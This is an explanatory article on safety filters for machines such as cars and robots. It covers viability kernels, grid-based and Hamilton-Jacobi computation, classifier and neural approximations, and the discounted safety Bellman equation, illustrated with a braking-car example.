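# Learned viability kernels for safety filters when the state is only partly observed

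## Safety filters, viability kernels and hidden state

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any action that would make a later failure unavoidable. Engineers place such filters between a machine, such as a car, a drone or a walking robot, and a controller they cannot fully verify, often a neural network trained by trial and error. To do this, the filter must identify the states from which the machine can still avoid failure. Mathematicians call the set of those states the viability kernel. For most machines of practical interest, nobody can compute this set exactly, so engineers approximate it, increasingly with learned functions. The kernel also depends on the full state of the machine, but sensors often measure only part of it.

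### A car and a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. The controller chooses an acceleration, from full braking at a = 5 m/s² to full throttle, and the car has no reverse gear. The only requirement is that the car never hits the wall, so every state with d ≥ 0 is acceptable at the moment it occurs, including a standstill with the bumper just touching the wall.

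Being clear of the wall now is a poor test of safety. When the car is 6 m from the wall and travelling at 10 m/s, no available action can prevent a collision. Full braking slows the car at a = 5 m/s², so from an initial speed v it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. At 10 m/s, the car needs two seconds and 10 m to stop. If it starts braking 6 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

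The car can avoid the wall exactly when d ≥ v²/(2a), the stopping distance under full braking. During full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a car that satisfies the inequality continues to satisfy it and stops with the initial difference to spare. A car that violates it hits the wall even under full braking, and sooner if it brakes less hard. The required distance is 2.5 m at 5 m/s, 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s.

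According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no safety constraint now can still lead to a state from which no later action can prevent catastrophe.

### Kernels and invariant sets

The state x is a set of variables that suffices to predict how the system will behave. For the car, x is the pair (d, v). The action u is what the controller can set, and the disturbance w is everything the model cannot predict, such as wind, wear or modelling error. The next state is x⁺ = f(x, u, w). The designer specifies a failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter. The constraint set K contains all other states.

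Without disturbances, a set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some action leads to a next state that is also in it. A controller that starts inside such a set can stay there forever, and if the set lies within K, it can avoid failure forever. An easy example is the set of all states in which the car stands still, but *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that customers may return a robot that never moves. A more useful set is d ≥ v²/6, which the car can maintain by braking at 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, this set requires a distance of about 16.7 m, which is more than the brakes need.

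The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within K. A largest one exists because any union of controlled invariant sets is itself controlled invariant. From any state in the union, the controller can follow the policy for a set that contains that state. The argument takes more work in continuous time, and Aubin gives a proof in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions*. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) calls the kernel's complement the unviability kernel and notes that every trajectory starting there fails within finite time.

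It is often convenient to describe the kernel by a function instead of a set. Let l(x) be the safety margin of a state, which for the car is simply d. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that the system reaches under the best possible control. For the car

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a),

and the kernel consists of the states where V is at least zero. The value also tells the engineer how much room is left, which a bare yes or no does not.

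The word "safe" has different meanings in this literature. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as a controlled invariant set that avoids failure. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call every state outside the failure set safe, so some of the states they call safe lead inevitably to failure.

Disturbances make the kernel smaller. Suppose a downhill slope can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s² at any moment. The car can then count on only 4 m/s², and the distance it needs to stop from 10 m/s grows from 10 m to 12.5 m. The kernel that remains when an opponent picks the disturbance is called the discriminating kernel. In *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994) describe the problem as a contest between Ursule, who wants to steer the system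 into a target, and Victor, who wants to keep it out. In discrete time, the discriminating kernel is the largest closed subset of K in which Victor can answer every move of Ursule's with one that keeps the state in the subset.

Liniger and Lygeros (2017) point out in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* that the definition lets Victor, the controller, see the current move of Ursule, the disturbance, before he makes his own. In the recursion of Hsu and colleagues, the controller chooses first. The order doesn't matter for the braking car, because full braking is best on every slope, but it does matter when the right action depends on the disturbance. For example, suppose a position must stay at zero and changes by u + w at each step, where the control u and the disturbance w are each either −1 or +1. A controller that sees w first can always cancel it, while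 one that must choose u first can fail at the first step. Filters on real machines seldom measure a disturbance such as a gust before they act, so a kernel computed as if they did can be too large for them.

The invariance kernel is the largest closed set from which every trajectory stays within K, whatever inputs are applied. In the car example it is empty, because full throttle leads to the wall from every state. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) distinguishes the terms by the inputs to the system: invariant sets are for systems with no control input, viable sets for systems with control but no disturbance, and discriminating sets for systems with both.

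The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin started viability theory in 1976 by translating the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics, according to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011). He represented chance with a differential inclusion, x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)), which permits several velocities at each state where an ordinary differential equation permits one, and necessity with the requirement that x(t) remain in K at every instant. Aubin had economies and living systems in mind rather than machines. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) treats prices as the controls that keep consumption within scarce supplies, and describes the theory as still too young for engineering use. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1991) dates the first viability theorem to Nagumo in 1942. Control theorists used the term "controlled invariant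 sets" for what Aubin's school called viability domains, as *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) notes.

### The three parts of a safety filter

Hsu and colleagues show that many safety filters, developed by separate research communities under different names, share a three-part structure. A monitor determines whether a proposed action is safe. A backup policy is a controller designed only to keep the system out of the failure set. An intervention rule specifies what the system does when the monitor rejects an action.

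The monitor may approve an action only if the system has not already failed and the backup policy could keep it safe from the next state onward under every disturbance the model allows. The intervention rule must never send the machine an action that fails this check as long as the backup policy's own action passes it. Safety for all time then follows by induction. At the start, the backup policy can keep the system safe. It still can after an approved action, by the definition of approval, and after one of its own actions, because a policy that keeps the system safe does so at every later step. The filter must preserve the option of using the backup policy, even if it never does.

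In the car example, the filter acts ten times a second, its backup policy is full braking, and its monitor uses the exact kernel. At 11 m and 10 m/s, the controller proposes holding speed. The monitor accepts this because the car will be at 10 m a tenth of a second later, exactly on the boundary of the kernel. At 10.5 m, the monitor rejects the same proposal because it would put the car at 9.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s and needing 10 m to stop. A filter that switches to its backup policy then brakes at 5 m/s². A filter that chooses the closest acceptable action brakes at about 2.5 m/s², just enough to reach the boundary again. Eisele and colleagues use a closest-action rule.

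A filter built on the exact kernel intervenes as little as safety allows. It blocks an action only if the next state could lie outside the kernel, where no policy can guarantee that the system avoids failure. Any filter with a valid guarantee would also have to block that action. A filter built on a smaller invariant set blocks more actions. If the car's filter used the set d ≥ v²/6 instead of the kernel, it would intervene at nearly 17 m.

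Hsu and colleagues state this as a proposition and conclude that the filter never changes the actions of the best safe controller, because it would pass all of them. A designer can therefore train a controller for the task alone, run it behind the filter, and in principle get the same performance as from solving the task and safety problems together.

A least-restrictive filter intervenes "as little as possible" in the sense that it refuses the fewest actions, but a driver may not experience it that way. If the filter does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely, control can switch back and forth near the boundary and make the motion jerky. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a least-restrictive filter with its own filter, designed around the human driver, in AI-assisted motorsport. The paper's filter intervened significantly more smoothly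 and preserved significantly more of the driver's agency.

The larger obstacle is computation. The standard algorithm starts from the constraint set and repeatedly deletes states from which no action keeps the system in the remaining set, until there are no more to delete. It usually needs a grid over the whole state space, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. When the computation is impractical, designers approximate the kernel or settle for part of it. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) looks for a smaller invariant set with a known control law for the orientation of rotating bodies. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews methods that use a backup policy to show that the system can still recover.

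Whatever set the filter uses, its guarantee is conditional on a model. In the car example, it depends on the assumed braking deceleration of 5 m/s². A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within an assumed bound. A probabilistic guarantee allows a small chance of failure under an assumed distribution, so it can fail to protect against rare but serious events. Eisele and colleagues count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure with high probability over a finite horizon, because the noise in their model is unbounded and a guarantee for all time would be meaningless.

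### When the sensors do not show the state

Suppose the road may be dry or slippery. The car can brake at 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 2 m/s² on a slippery one, so the safe distance at 10 m/s is 10 m on the dry road and 25 m on the slippery one. The car's camera measures distance and speed accurately, but the two roads look the same in the image.

Grip is now a third state variable. The kernel is no harder to write down than before. It is still d ≥ v²/(2a), where a is now 5 on a dry road or 2 on a slippery one. But the filter cannot determine whether the car is inside it. At 15 m and 10 m/s, the car is well inside the kernel on a dry road and outside it on a slippery one, and the camera image is the same in both cases.

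A system is partially observable when its observations do not determine its state. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) formalizes this with some state variables observable and the rest hidden, and lets the environment choose any next state that the rules permit. Control methods rely heavily on the state being Markovian. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains, once a Markovian state is known, the past contains nothing more of use for predicting the future. A single camera image lacks this property, so the past still helps with prediction.

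The observation history at time t is the record of all observations and actions so far, written (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), where aₜ denotes an action, not braking. This history can contain information that no single image provides. If the car slowed at 3 m/s² a moment ago, the road under it was not slippery, because a car cannot brake that hard on a slippery road. If the car has only coasted, the road may or may not be slippery. Two cars at the same distance and speed, with identical images, may therefore require different decisions. Actions can also provide information, since braking firmly reveals the road's grip as well as slowing the car.

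The definition of a safety filter still applies when the state is only partly observed. Hsu and colleagues define the filter on an information state, which is everything the controller knows that is relevant to its decisions, and they count any information state that does not rule out a collision as a failure. In one of their examples, a robot moves through an unmapped building, and its filter rejects every action after which the robot could not stop within the space it knows to be free. Known free space only grows, so a stop that was possible remains possible, and the guarantee holds even though most of the building is unknown. However, this argument requires the robot to know its own dynamics. If grip is hidden, the controller does not know how well its backup policy will perform, and a car that has not yet tested its brakes must keep 25 m clear ahead at 10 m/s to be certain of stopping.

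Evidence about a hidden variable can also arrive too late. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that heats up inside a hot region. An infrared camera shows the heat directly, while a colour camera shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left the region. The simulation tests whether a filter trained on such images learns to avoid overheating or only to avoid images that show its effects.

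Since the filter cannot fully observe the state, researchers give it one of three substitutes computed from the history. A state estimate is a single best guess, for instance from a Kalman filter, and the safety filter treats this guess as the true state. The belief support is the set of all states consistent with the observations and actions so far, and a filter that uses it approves an action only if that action is safe for every state in the set. A latent state is a vector that a learned encoder, usually a neural network, computes from the observations, and its components need not correspond to physical quantities.

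The choice changes how much distance the filter leaves for braking. If one road in three is slippery and the car has not yet braked hard, the average grip is 4 m/s². A filter that uses this average as its estimate leaves 12.5 m at 10 m/s, half the distance needed on a slippery road. A filter that uses the belief support allows for both kinds of road and leaves 25 m, which is 15 m more than needed on a dry road. With a latent state, the distance can't be calculated from the physics alone, because it depends on whether the encoder learned to represent grip.

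## Computing the viability kernel on a grid

The standard algorithm computes the viability kernel by elimination, deleting states from the constraint set K in rounds until a round deletes nothing. A state that survives one round may be able to avoid failure only by passing through a deleted state, so each round checks the remaining states against the smaller set. If S(x) is the set of states the system can reach from x in one step, and K⁰ = K, then round n + 1 computes

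Kⁿ⁺¹ = {x in Kⁿ : at least one state in S(x) is also in Kⁿ}.

### A worked example

Let the car's distance d and speed v be whole numbers. At each step the controller changes v by at most 1, keeping v ≥ 0, and then d falls by the new v. The constraint set is d ≥ 0.

At speed 4, the constraint set allows any distance d from 0 upward. The car can at best brake to speed 3, which carries it 3 units forward, so the first round deletes every state at speed 4 with d below 3. In the following step the car moves another 2 units, so the second round raises the minimum distance to 5. The third round adds 1 more unit and raises it to 6. After that the car can stand still, so the minimum stops rising. The table gives the smallest distance that survives each round.

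| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The final distances follow the formula v(v − 1)/2, the whole-number counterpart of the stopping distance v²/(2a).

If the computation stops after one round, the resulting set contains the state d = 3, v = 4. From there the car can brake to speed 3 and reach the wall exactly, but on the next step it must move at least 2 units, so it crashes. In general, Kⁿ contains the states from which the system can avoid failure for n more steps, which is weaker than avoiding it forever.

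A filter also needs a list of allowed actions. The procedure in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) alternately trims a list of states and a list of state-action pairs, so it produces both the viable states and the actions allowed in each. In the example, a car at speed 4 may brake from a distance of 6, but it may hold its speed only from a distance of 10, because holding uses 4 units and the car then still needs 6 to brake. The same iteration works when each "state" is a set of possible states.

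*An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1995) gives conditions under which the viability kernel is exactly the set of states that survive every round. K must be closed and bounded, S(x) must be closed, and a small change in x must not add successors far from those already in S(x). If K is unbounded, a system may be able to survive any given number of steps but not forever. For example, suppose a controller can pick any whole number n, after which the system fails in exactly n steps. No round deletes the starting state, even though the system fails whichever n the controller picks.

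### From continuous motion to a finite grid

Real machines move continuously, so there is no "next step" to check. Frankowska and Quincampoix instead look for boundary points of K at which every available velocity points outward. For the car, these are the points with d = 0 and v > 0. Their algorithm deletes a small ball around each such point, with the radius chosen so that the ball provably contains no viable state. The balls are larger where the system leaves K faster. Deleting only the points themselves would not work, because the kernel is a closed set, so the algorithm must add the boundary back after each deletion, and this would restore the deleted points.

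Patrick Saint-Pierre published a method in 1994 that is easier to program. It first replaces continuous motion with steps of length ρ. The simplest such step, the Euler step, treats the velocity as constant for the whole step, but on its own it can delete viable states. For example, suppose K is the disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, and a point in K circles the origin at one radian per second. The point never leaves K, so the kernel is the whole disc. But an Euler step follows the tangent, which multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + ρ²). Repeated steps spiral outward, so the algorithm deletes everything except the centre, however small ρ is.

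Saint-Pierre corrects for this by letting the state land anywhere within the largest possible error of an Euler step's endpoint. Let M be the highest speed at which the state can move within K, and let ℓ bound how much the available velocities change per unit of distance between states. After a time s the state has moved at most Ms, so its velocity differs by at most ℓMs from one that was available at the start. Over a step of duration ρ, these differences add up to an error of at most (Mℓ/2)ρ². For the circling point, M and ℓ are both 1, so the allowance is ρ²/2, which is enough to bring the point back into the disc.

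With this allowance, any true trajectory observed every ρ seconds is also a trajectory of the stepwise system, so the method never deletes a viable state. It keeps some states that are not viable, but these disappear as ρ shrinks to zero. The convergence proof in Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre assumes that K is closed, that speeds within K are bounded, and that ℓ is finite. It also assumes that the available velocities at each state form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convexity means that a system able to move at two velocities can also move at any weighted average of them.

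The method then replaces the state space with a finite grid. A step from one grid point rarely lands exactly on another, so the method expands the set of states a step can reach by the largest distance between any state and its nearest grid point. Because the grid is finite, the deletion must end after finitely many rounds.

The grid must be fine enough for the time step. Suppose the grid points are 5 m apart and each step lasts 0.1 s. At 20 m/s the car moves 2 m per step, so it lands within 2.5 m, half the spacing, of the grid point where it started. The method therefore accepts the starting point as its own successor, and a car at full speed appears able to stay in front of the wall forever. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by requiring the spacing to shrink in proportion to the square of the time step ρ, or faster. Halving the time step then requires quartering the spacing,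 which multiplies the number of points in a two-variable grid by sixteen.

Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre extend the result to Hölder-continuous systems, where the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states raised to a power β ≤ 1. For these systems, the enlargement is ℓρ^(1+β). A draining water tank has β = ½ because its outflow speed is proportional to the square root of the depth. They illustrate the method on a point in the plane that drifts away from the origin at a speed equal to its distance from the origin, while the control can push it in any direction at speed c. When K is a square of side 2 centered on the origin and c is at most 1, the kernel is the disc of radius c around the origin, because outside that disc the drift is faster than the control.

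When disturbances act on the system, a state survives a round only if, for every disturbance, the controller has a response that keeps the next state in the remaining set. Suppose ice may carry the whole-number car one extra unit in any step in which it moves. Over successive rounds, the required distance at speed 4 is then 0, 4, 7 and 9 instead of 0, 3, 5 and 6. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that the method still converges to the discriminating kernel, with the same enlargement of the Euler step. They assume bounded speeds, a finite ℓ and, for each disturbance, a convex set of velocities for the controller to choose from. They also show that testing a sample of the disturbances in each round is enough, provided the samples eventually fill out the whole set. An unfinished run with sampled disturbances can retain even more states that lie outside the kernel, since the samples may not yet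 include the disturbance that defeats the controller.

### The same computation as an equation

The elimination algorithm records only whether a state survives. A variant records the safety margin as well. It starts with V₀ = l and computes

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of Vₖ(f(x, u)) }.

The new value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value available at the next step. For the whole-number car at d = 3, v = 4, successive rounds give 3, 0, −2 and −3, after which the value stops changing. The states with Vₖ ≥ 0 are exactly those that survive k rounds of deletion.

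In continuous time, the value function becomes V(x, t), which counts only the margins between time t and a final time T. Control engineers compute it by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, and they usually describe the complement of the kernel, which they call the backward reachable tube. In the notation used here, the equation in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) is

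min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where

H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

Here f is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the gradient of V, so H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, when the control is chosen to raise V and the disturbance to lower it. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the decrease in remaining time. The condition at time T holds because the smallest future margin is the present margin when no time is left.

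Both terms in the braces must be at least zero, and at least one must equal zero. The term l − V cannot be negative, because the smallest margin from now on cannot exceed the margin now. If it is positive, the worst moment is still to come, and the first term must be zero, so V stays constant along the best trajectory. If l = V, the worst moment is now, and V may rise afterwards, as it would for a car driving away from the wall. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) explains that the outer minimum is needed because V must capture the worst margin over the whole period, not just the margin at its end. An equation with such a minimum is called a variational inequality.

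The braking car satisfies it. The gradient of V = d − v²/(2a) is (1, −v/a). Under full braking, d changes at rate −v and v at rate −a, so H = −v + v = 0. V does not depend on time once the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, so the first term is zero. The second term, l − V, is the stopping distance.

V can have kinks where it has no gradient, for instance where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. Mathematicians therefore use a generalized solution, called the viscosity solution, that still identifies the correct V.

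Solvers store V at every grid point, start from V = l at time T and work backward. Each backward step begins with a tentative update from H, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes. The solver in Weekly and Bayen's *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) then keeps the old value wherever the new one is higher, because a longer horizon can only lower the minimum. As in the elimination algorithm, stopping too soon can leave unsafe states marked as safe. At 6 m and 10 m/s, a horizon of half a second gives V = 1.6 m, although the true value is −4 m.

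### Inner and outer approximation

A filter that uses an inner approximation, which lies within the true kernel, may refuse safe actions. If it uses an outer approximation, which contains the true kernel, it may accept actions that make failure unavoidable.

Every unfinished run of the elimination algorithm gives an outer approximation, because the algorithm removes only doomed states and has not yet removed them all. Saint-Pierre's enlargement also makes the approximation larger, since it lets the controller shift the state slightly at every step, which no real controller can do. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), his algorithm approaches the kernel from outside and generally includes some non-viable points, though proportionally fewer as the grid becomes finer. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) caution, however, in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability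 Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, that a kernel computed on a fixed grid may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation, and that ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi solvers guarantee neither. Convergence theorems don't rule this out for the particular grid a filter uses, because they cover only the limit as the spacing goes to zero.

Liniger and Lygeros get a guaranteed inner approximation by treating the rounding error as an adversarial disturbance. If a state is within r of a grid point, and one step magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, then the two successors are within Lr of each other. The method adds a disturbance of that size and computes the discriminating kernel. The guarantee then covers every state in the cell around an accepted grid point, while the plain algorithm covers at best the grid points.

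Liniger and Lygeros compared the plain kernel with the inner approximation on miniature race cars. On a grid of 157 million points, the plain kernel took 12 hours to compute and the inner approximation took 110 hours. In a simulation of 10,000 time steps, the car left the track limits in 3 steps with the plain kernel and in 6 with the inner approximation. These counts are too small to rank the two methods. The guarantee also applied only to the planner's simplified model, and the simulation used a more detailed one. From their simulations and experiments, they conclude that the inner approximation gives safer driving with slightly longer lap times.

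Tabbara and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on V for each grid cell. For each action, they find all the cells in which the system might land, then use the worst of these for the lower bound and the best for the upper bound. A positive lower bound proves that the whole cell is safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, and the computation covers every available action, the whole cell lies outside the viability kernel. The algorithm can split the undecided cells and recompute their bounds. For a simulated car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle, a uniform grid of 1.7 million cells left about 17% undecided.

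Both bounds start from the present margin and fall from round to round. The upper bound is valid at every round, so it can prove that a cell is doomed before the computation finishes. Proving that a cell is safe requires waiting until the lower bound stops falling, because it is not valid before then.

### The cost of dimension

A grid with 100 points per axis has 10⁴ points for two state variables, 10⁸ for four and 10¹⁶ for eight. At four bytes per value, these grids take up 40 kilobytes, 400 megabytes and 40 million gigabytes. For systems that also switch between N modes of operation, such as a robot with several gaits, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports computational requirements that also grow with N².

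Faster hardware helps most when there are few variables. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the solution while a robot is moving. Recomputing is useful because a stored solution is valid only for the obstacles and disturbances assumed when it was computed. At the same time per grid point, however, the eight-variable grid would take more than five years, not counting the additional, shorter time steps that a finer grid needs.

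Coarser grids save memory but lose accuracy. Tabbara and colleagues used up 18 gigabytes of memory after classifying 11.5% of the state space in a five-variable problem in which a car also had to reach a target. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), the value function for a six-variable vehicle model took over 115 hours to compute on a deliberately coarsened grid and filled 2.4 gigabytes. If the file held one four-byte number per grid point, the grid had at most about 29 points per axis. The vehicle crashed before completing a three-lap trial because interpolation between the stored values was too inaccurate.

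Better interpolation reduces the number of grid points needed for a given accuracy. *Approximating Backstop Viability Kernels* (Deffuant, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) studies a special class of kernels on grids with n points per axis. The error shrinks like 1/n when each state takes the label of its nearest grid point, and like 1/n² when the boundary is made of simplices. In eight dimensions, halving the error takes 256 times as many points with nearest-point labels and 16 times as many with simplices.

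Learned methods replace the table of grid values with a classifier or a neural network. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trained neural value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. In 80 dimensions, a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁶⁰ points. The convergence theorems for grids do not apply to such networks.

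## Learning the kernel with classifiers and neural value functions

A learned substitute for the grid is either a classifier, which labels each state as inside or outside the kernel, or a neural value function, which estimates V(x).

### Nearest neighbours and support vectors

Kalisiak and van de Panne (2004), in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, used one of the simplest classifiers, which gives a new state the label of the nearest stored state. They drew the stored states at random and used a slow but trusted procedure, which they call an oracle, to label each one by whether the system could still avoid failure from it. The method discards samples far from the boundary between the two labels because they have little effect on how new states are classified. For a simulated car with three state variables, the method let a user steer freely around a track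 and intervened only to keep the car from leaving it.

Kalisiak and van de Panne considered false-safe errors the key problem because they let the system leave the kernel undetected. They suggested shrinking the estimated kernel by a small percentage as a precaution, but had not tried it. The method also depends on the oracle, which must already be able to identify viable states.

Deffuant, Chapel and Martin (2007), in *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines*, removed the oracle by putting the classifier inside the elimination algorithm. A support vector machine separates two groups of labelled points with a boundary that keeps as far as possible from both. It computes a function

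g(x) = Σ cᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

where yᵢ is the label of training point xᵢ, +1 or −1, and k measures how similar two points are. Training sets the weights cᵢ and the offset b. Most weights come out as zero, and the few points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Confusingly, k is also called a kernel, but it has nothing to do with viability.

Chapel and Deffuant (2006), in *SVM Viability Controller Active Learning*, set out the algorithm:

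1. Cover the constraint set K with a grid, and let h be the largest distance from any state in K to its nearest grid point. Take K itself as the first approximation of the kernel.
2. For each grid point, look for an action whose next state lies in the current approximation or within μh of it. Label the point +1 if there is one and −1 otherwise.
3. Fit a support vector machine to the labels. The states on its positive side form the next approximation.
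4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The system's Lipschitz constant μ is the magnification factor that Liniger and Lygeros call L, so the tolerance μh covers the error from rounding a state to its nearest grid point.

For example, let x⁺ = 2x + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.5, and let K be the interval from −1 to 1. The true kernel is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. With grid points 0.1 apart, h is 0.05, μ is 2 and the tolerance is 0.1. In the first round, the point 0.8 gets the label +1 because its best next state is 1.1, which is within 0.1 of K. The point 0.9 gets −1 because its best next state is 1.3. If the classifier puts the boundary halfway between differently labelled neighbours, successive rounds place it at 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, where it stays.

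### What the classifier must satisfy

The algorithm converges to the true kernel as the grid becomes finer only if the fitted boundary stays close to the labels. Chapel and Deffuant (2011), in *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines*, give explicit conditions for a related problem, finding the states that can reach a target within a given time without leaving K. They describe the conditions for viability kernels as similar. There are two:

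- Every state that the classifier places outside has a grid point labelled −1 within distance h.
- Every state that it places inside has a grid point labelled +1 within some fixed multiple of h.

The condition on outside states ensures that the approximation contains the kernel in every round. Suppose x is viable and the current approximation contains the kernel. Some action then takes x to a state in the approximation, and the same action takes every grid point within h of x to within μh of that state. All these grid points therefore get the label +1, so the classifier cannot place x outside. The condition on inside states makes the approximation converge to the kernel as the grid becomes finer, because a state can stay inside only if a nearby grid point has passed the test.

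A filter needs an inner approximation, and the 2011 paper obtains one by reversing the rules. A grid point now gets the label +1 only if some action takes it at least μh deep into the current approximation. The strict distance h applies to inside states and the looser distance to outside states. If the classifier places x inside, a grid point within h of x has an action that leads at least μh deep, so the same action keeps x inside. For the kernel problem, this makes the final set controlled invariant. In the doubling example, the boundary moves to 0.75, 0.55 and then 0.45, just inside the true value of 0.5.

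| Grid spacing | Inner boundary | True boundary | Outer boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.515 |

The inner version converges only under an extra assumption about the dynamics. In the target problem, every state strictly inside the (n + 1)-step set must have some action that leads strictly inside the n-step set. Chapel and Deffuant give no rate of convergence, but the gap between the two approximations bounds the error. They tested both on a simulated boat that has to reach an island in a river. Only the controller built on the inner approximation was guaranteed to get there.

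A support vector machine does not necessarily meet these conditions. Its smooth boundary may put a labelled point in a corner on the wrong side. Chapel and Deffuant report that they generally found parameters that worked, but that this is not guaranteed.

In return, the method provides a formula for the boundary. A controller can follow the gradient of g to find an action that leads further inside the kernel, and can optimize several steps at once. With only a list of viable grid points, the controller would have to try actions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the number of control inputs.

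### Choosing which points to label

The method still uses a grid over the state space, and the time to train a support vector machine grows with the square of the number of examples. Chapel and Deffuant therefore use active learning to select examples near the boundary. In one round, a point's label can change only if the system can move from that point across the current boundary, so the algorithm ignores points further from the boundary than the system can travel. When a point near the boundary gets the label −1, the algorithm tests a partner point 2h further in. If the partner gets +1, the new boundary must run between them, and both points join the training set. The algorithm also checks points on the edge of K, where the classifier has few examples and can be wrong.

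They tested this on a model of a population that must stay within fixed limits while its growth rate can change only gradually. With two state variables, the algorithm used at most 234 of the 2,601 grid points, or 9%, and found a very similar kernel. With four variables, it used 51,370 of 194,481, or 26%, but this test was easier than a typical four-variable problem because two of the variables never changed. The number of examples still grows exponentially with the number of variables, roughly as it would for a full grid with one variable fewer. The algorithm also needs a model that predicts the next state from any grid point under any action.

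### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Value functions open the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates from experience. Once the grid recursion for V stops changing, the value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The grid computation starts from V = l, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values, from which the same recursion can converge to a wrong solution. For example, if every margin l(x) is above −100, the constant function V = −100 satisfies the equation at every state, because the smaller of l(x) and −100 is −100.

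Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − λ) l(x) + λ min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

with λ between 0 and 1. One can read λ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If it ends, only the present margin counts. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, reach a unique solution through a different discounted formulation.

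The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most c at every state. Their best next values also differ by at most c, and taking the minimum with the same l(x) cannot widen the gap. The update multiplies this minimum by λ and adds (1 − λ) l(x), which is the same for both, so the updated guesses differ by at most λc. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting point. The constant −100 is no longer a solution, because the (1 − λ) l(x) term raises it.

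The discount also biases the value function towards false-safe errors. Applying the discounted update to the true value function V gives (1 − λ) l + λV. This is at least V, because the present margin l is never below the smallest future margin, and further updates cannot lower the result. The discounted value is therefore never lower than the true value.

The whole-number car at distance 9 and speed 5 needs a distance of 10 to stop. Under full braking its margins are 9, 5, 2, 0 and −1, so the true value is −1. With λ = 0.99, the discounted value is about −0.80, which has the correct sign. With λ = 0.9 it is about 0.86, so a filter would accept a state in which a crash is unavoidable, even though the computation was exact. The error arises because each step back from the crash mixes in some of the margin the car still has at that step.

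A λ close to 1 reduces the bias but slows convergence. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the initial error takes 22 rounds at λ = 0.9 and 230 at λ = 0.99. Designers raise λ gradually during training.

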